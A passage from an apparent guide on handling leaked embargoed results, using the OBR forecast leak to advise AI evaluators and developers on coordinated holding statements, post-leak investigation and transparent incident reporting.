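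The Fraser of Allander Institute, which studies the Scottish economy, proposes a shorter period of secrecy in *Three months of leaks*. About three weeks before the chancellor announces her decisions, everyone would get the forecast on which she bases them. The Treasury objects that people would then speculate about how the government would respond. An AI evaluator can adopt part of the idea by publishing its methods and release date early, which leaves people less to guess about.

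When a rumour might lead people to do something dangerous, the publisher can give advice that would be right whether or not the rumour is true. For example, advising people to keep installing security updates neither confirms nor denies the rumour. If the rumour contains real results that only some people have, the publisher should treat it as a leak and apply the publish-or-hold rule.

Organisations that publish results together need one prepared reply to questions about them. Suppose the developer answers "no comment", the evaluator says it can't discuss the results before Wednesday, and the government institute says it sees no immediate danger. A reporter who phones all three learns that there are results, when they are due and roughly how serious they are. The two US government statements of December 2, 2026, showed how much confusion different wording can cause, even without a rumour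 to answer. The shared reply might be: "We publish our results at a set time and don't comment on them, or on rumours about them, before then." Because a sudden switch to "no comment" is a clue, all three should start using the reply when testing begins.

### Finding out what went wrong

The review should start with questions that separate one route from another:

| Question | Where to look | What the answer can show |
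|---|---|---|
| Which version got out? | Version numbers and marked wording | An old draft points to the people and systems that held that draft |
| When was the first sign of a leak? | Posts, trades and news alerts | A sign before the upload means the public website wasn't the only route |
| Did anyone request the file before it existed? | Website and delivery network logs | Somebody was guessing the address |
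| Who opened an advance copy just before the leak? | Record of openings | Whom to ask first |
| Did the last release leak too? | Old logs and old news alerts | How long the weakness has existed |

The last of these questions led the OBR's first inquiry to the March leak. In Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025), a minister told MPs that this underlined how serious the situation was.

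The NCSC worked from logs of website, file transfer and account activity, and records of the site's plugins and page edits. It still couldn't confirm much of the OBR's timeline, because those records don't include phone calls or emails. Notes started in the first five minutes may therefore be the only record of who knew what, and when. The web team should also not rebuild the server until somebody has copied its logs.

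The OBR's openness afterwards is a good model. It published a first account within five days. In February 2026 it released the NCSC's technical report alongside the Treasury's review and a letter to the Treasury Committee, according to its *Publication of the National Cyber Security Centre’s report into early access*. In June it reported its progress against the recommendations. Other small publishers should also find it useful that the OBR admitted in its annual report that its risk controls hadn't identified this risk.

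An AI publisher should likewise release the cause, a timeline, the number of people known to have had access and what it has changed. It should describe early counts as minimums, since the OBR's first figure was far too low. It doesn't need to name a junior employee who chose the wrong setting. If the fault is in software that other publishers use, it should warn the supplier and those publishers before describing the fault in public, because the description could lead to more leaks.
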